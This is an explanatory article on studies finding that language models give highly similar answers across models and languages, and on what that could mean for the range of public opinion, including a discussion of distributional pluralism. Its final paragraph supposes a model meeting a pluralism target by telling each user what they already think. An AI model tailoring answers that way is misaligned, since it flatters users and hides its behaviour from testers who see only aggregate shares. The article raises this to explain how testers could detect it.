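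Both teams found that a few ideas dominate the models' answers. In the original team's data from 43 models, 90% of the answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since ancient Greece, and neither team had a reliable set of human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

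*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with freely downloadable weights on 390 prompts in 13 languages, with 50 answers per prompt. It also used human answers that volunteers had written for an earlier project.

| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

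One model's answers were more alike than different people's answers in all 13 languages. Answers from two different models were more alike than answers from two people in every language except Basque. The same-model result also held when Davey and colleagues counted short sequences of characters that the answers had in common, so it doesn't depend on one measure. Using several models would restore some variety, though probably not as much as asking several people.

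Each prompt had only about three human answers, and the study left out the proprietary models behind the most popular chatbots. The measure can also count failed answers as varied, as it did when some very small models wrote gibberish in Japanese and Basque. Among the models tested, those that translated better into a language tended to give less varied answers in it, so better models may not solve the problem.

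Training on reply-level scores might contribute to the sameness of models' answers. If people like two answers equally but an automated grader gives one 0.81 and the other 0.80, a model trained only to maximize the score should always give the first. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that automated graders matched the average rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were similar in quality. They did not establish why models' answers are alike, or show that training for political balance makes them so.

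### From similar answers to narrower opinion

These studies measured how similar texts were, not what people think. Davey and colleagues infer a risk to human thought because most people hear from many other people but may all consult the same model. This inference depends partly on how much of what people hear comes from the model.

Suppose the residents of the town with ten arguments get some of their arguments from neighbours, as before, and the rest from the assistant that always repeats the same two.

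| Share of arguments that come from the assistant | Effective number of arguments |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 2 |

An assistant that always gives the same answers therefore has little direct effect if it supplies a tenth of what people hear. The effect could grow if neighbours began passing on the assistant's arguments. It could be smaller than the table suggests if the assistant replaced a source that was already uniform, such as a single local newspaper.

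The number of arguments people hear can fall without narrowing the range of their opinions. People who all hear the same two arguments can still disagree about which is stronger, and hearing the case against their own view might make some of them change sides.

Some research has measured what people produce or read. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which found that generative AI made individuals more creative but their collective work less diverse. This is closer to measuring an effect on people, but the study looked at creative work rather than political opinions. The Washington Post experiment with AI-written search answers measured what people read, not their opinions.

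Researchers could measure opinion directly by giving randomly chosen towns free access to an assistant for a year. Before and after, they would ask residents for their position on several local issues and the best arguments they knew on each side. If residents of the towns with the assistant collectively knew fewer arguments afterward but held as wide a range of positions as before, debate would have narrowed but opinion would not.

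### Shared facts and varied arguments

Some people would welcome more uniform answers. An assistant that told a mayor's supporters and opponents the same true stories would give them shared facts to argue from. In the congestion-charge example, any two residents who ask the assistant hear the same two arguments, one on each side. Two randomly chosen residents who ask their neighbours share an average of only 0.4 arguments, because they have a one-in-five chance of a match on each side.

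Others worry about what a uniform answer leaves out. One of the eight missing arguments might be that the charge would hurt care workers who drive between patients' homes. If no neighbour mentions it either, the council may approve the charge without considering an exemption. Any factual error in that answer would also reach everybody at once.

The goals of shared facts and varied opinion conflict less if the assistant chooses facts and arguments by different rules. Suppose each answer includes two facts from a pool of ten, plus one argument for a position and one against it. The assistant could give everyone the same two facts but draw the arguments at random.

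| What the assistant does | Facts two users have in common | Arguments two users have in common | Effective number of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixes the facts and varies the arguments | 2 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Varies both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |

The middle option comes close to what Cortico meant by variety, which was different opinions based on shared facts. It also keeps each answer balanced.

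But someone still has to choose the two facts, and the choice can favour one side. The middle option also leaves people less familiar with each other's reasons, because a resident may never have heard the argument that convinced another resident. An answer with all ten facts and all ten arguments would avoid both problems if people were willing to read it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about values. Someone who thinks the town's main problem is that residents don't understand each other will want more overlap, while someone who thinks it is that a minority is neglected will want more variety.

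### Distributional pluralism

A model meets the target of distributional pluralism if, over many answers to the same question, it expresses each view about as often as a chosen population holds it. If 60% of a town favours the congestion charge, 30% oppose it and 10% are undecided, about 600 of 1,000 answers should favour the charge, 300 should oppose it and 100 should be undecided.

A single answer cannot show whether a model passes this test. A model that meets the target would answer in favour 60% of the time, but a model that always repeats the majority view would also give that answer. Even five answers in favour would not reliably distinguish the two, since a model that met the target would produce five in a row about 8% of the time. The standard error for the 60% share is about 5 percentage points with 100 answers and about 1.5 with 1,000.

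Testers also need a way to decide which answers express the same view. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers express the same idea, so people or a well-checked classifier would have to label the views, and the test still depends on those item labels. It also needs a survey of a chosen population, and which population to choose is contentious. A model that matched the whole country's opinions on a language law might rarely express the majority view of the region where the law applies.

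The target is unsuitable for questions of fact. If 20% of people wrongly believe that unemployment rose last year, a model that matched the population would tell one user in five that it had. The target also conflicts with reply-level scores for balance. A model that states an opinion in favour of the charge in 60% of its answers breaks OpenAI's rule against personal political expression each time. A developer could avoid this conflict by applying the target to the arguments the model describes instead of its own opinions. The model could include one argument from each side in every answer and vary which ones it chooses.

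Such variety may be possible without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, varying the wording of the request. Telling a model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, cut the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. These figures exclude answers that the researchers' labelling model could not classify, and these instructions also produced more of them. But the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the answers were as good. The same instructions may not work for arguments about tax.

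A model could even meet the target exactly by telling all users what they already think. In the town, the 60% who favour the charge would get answers in favour, the 30% who oppose it would get answers against, and the undecided would get undecided ones. The overall shares would match the target, but nobody would see a different view. As with the posts on a forum, the list of answers doesn't include who received which one. Testers would therefore have to compare the answers that different groups receive. They could do this without collecting real users' politics by using test accounts with invented political histories.
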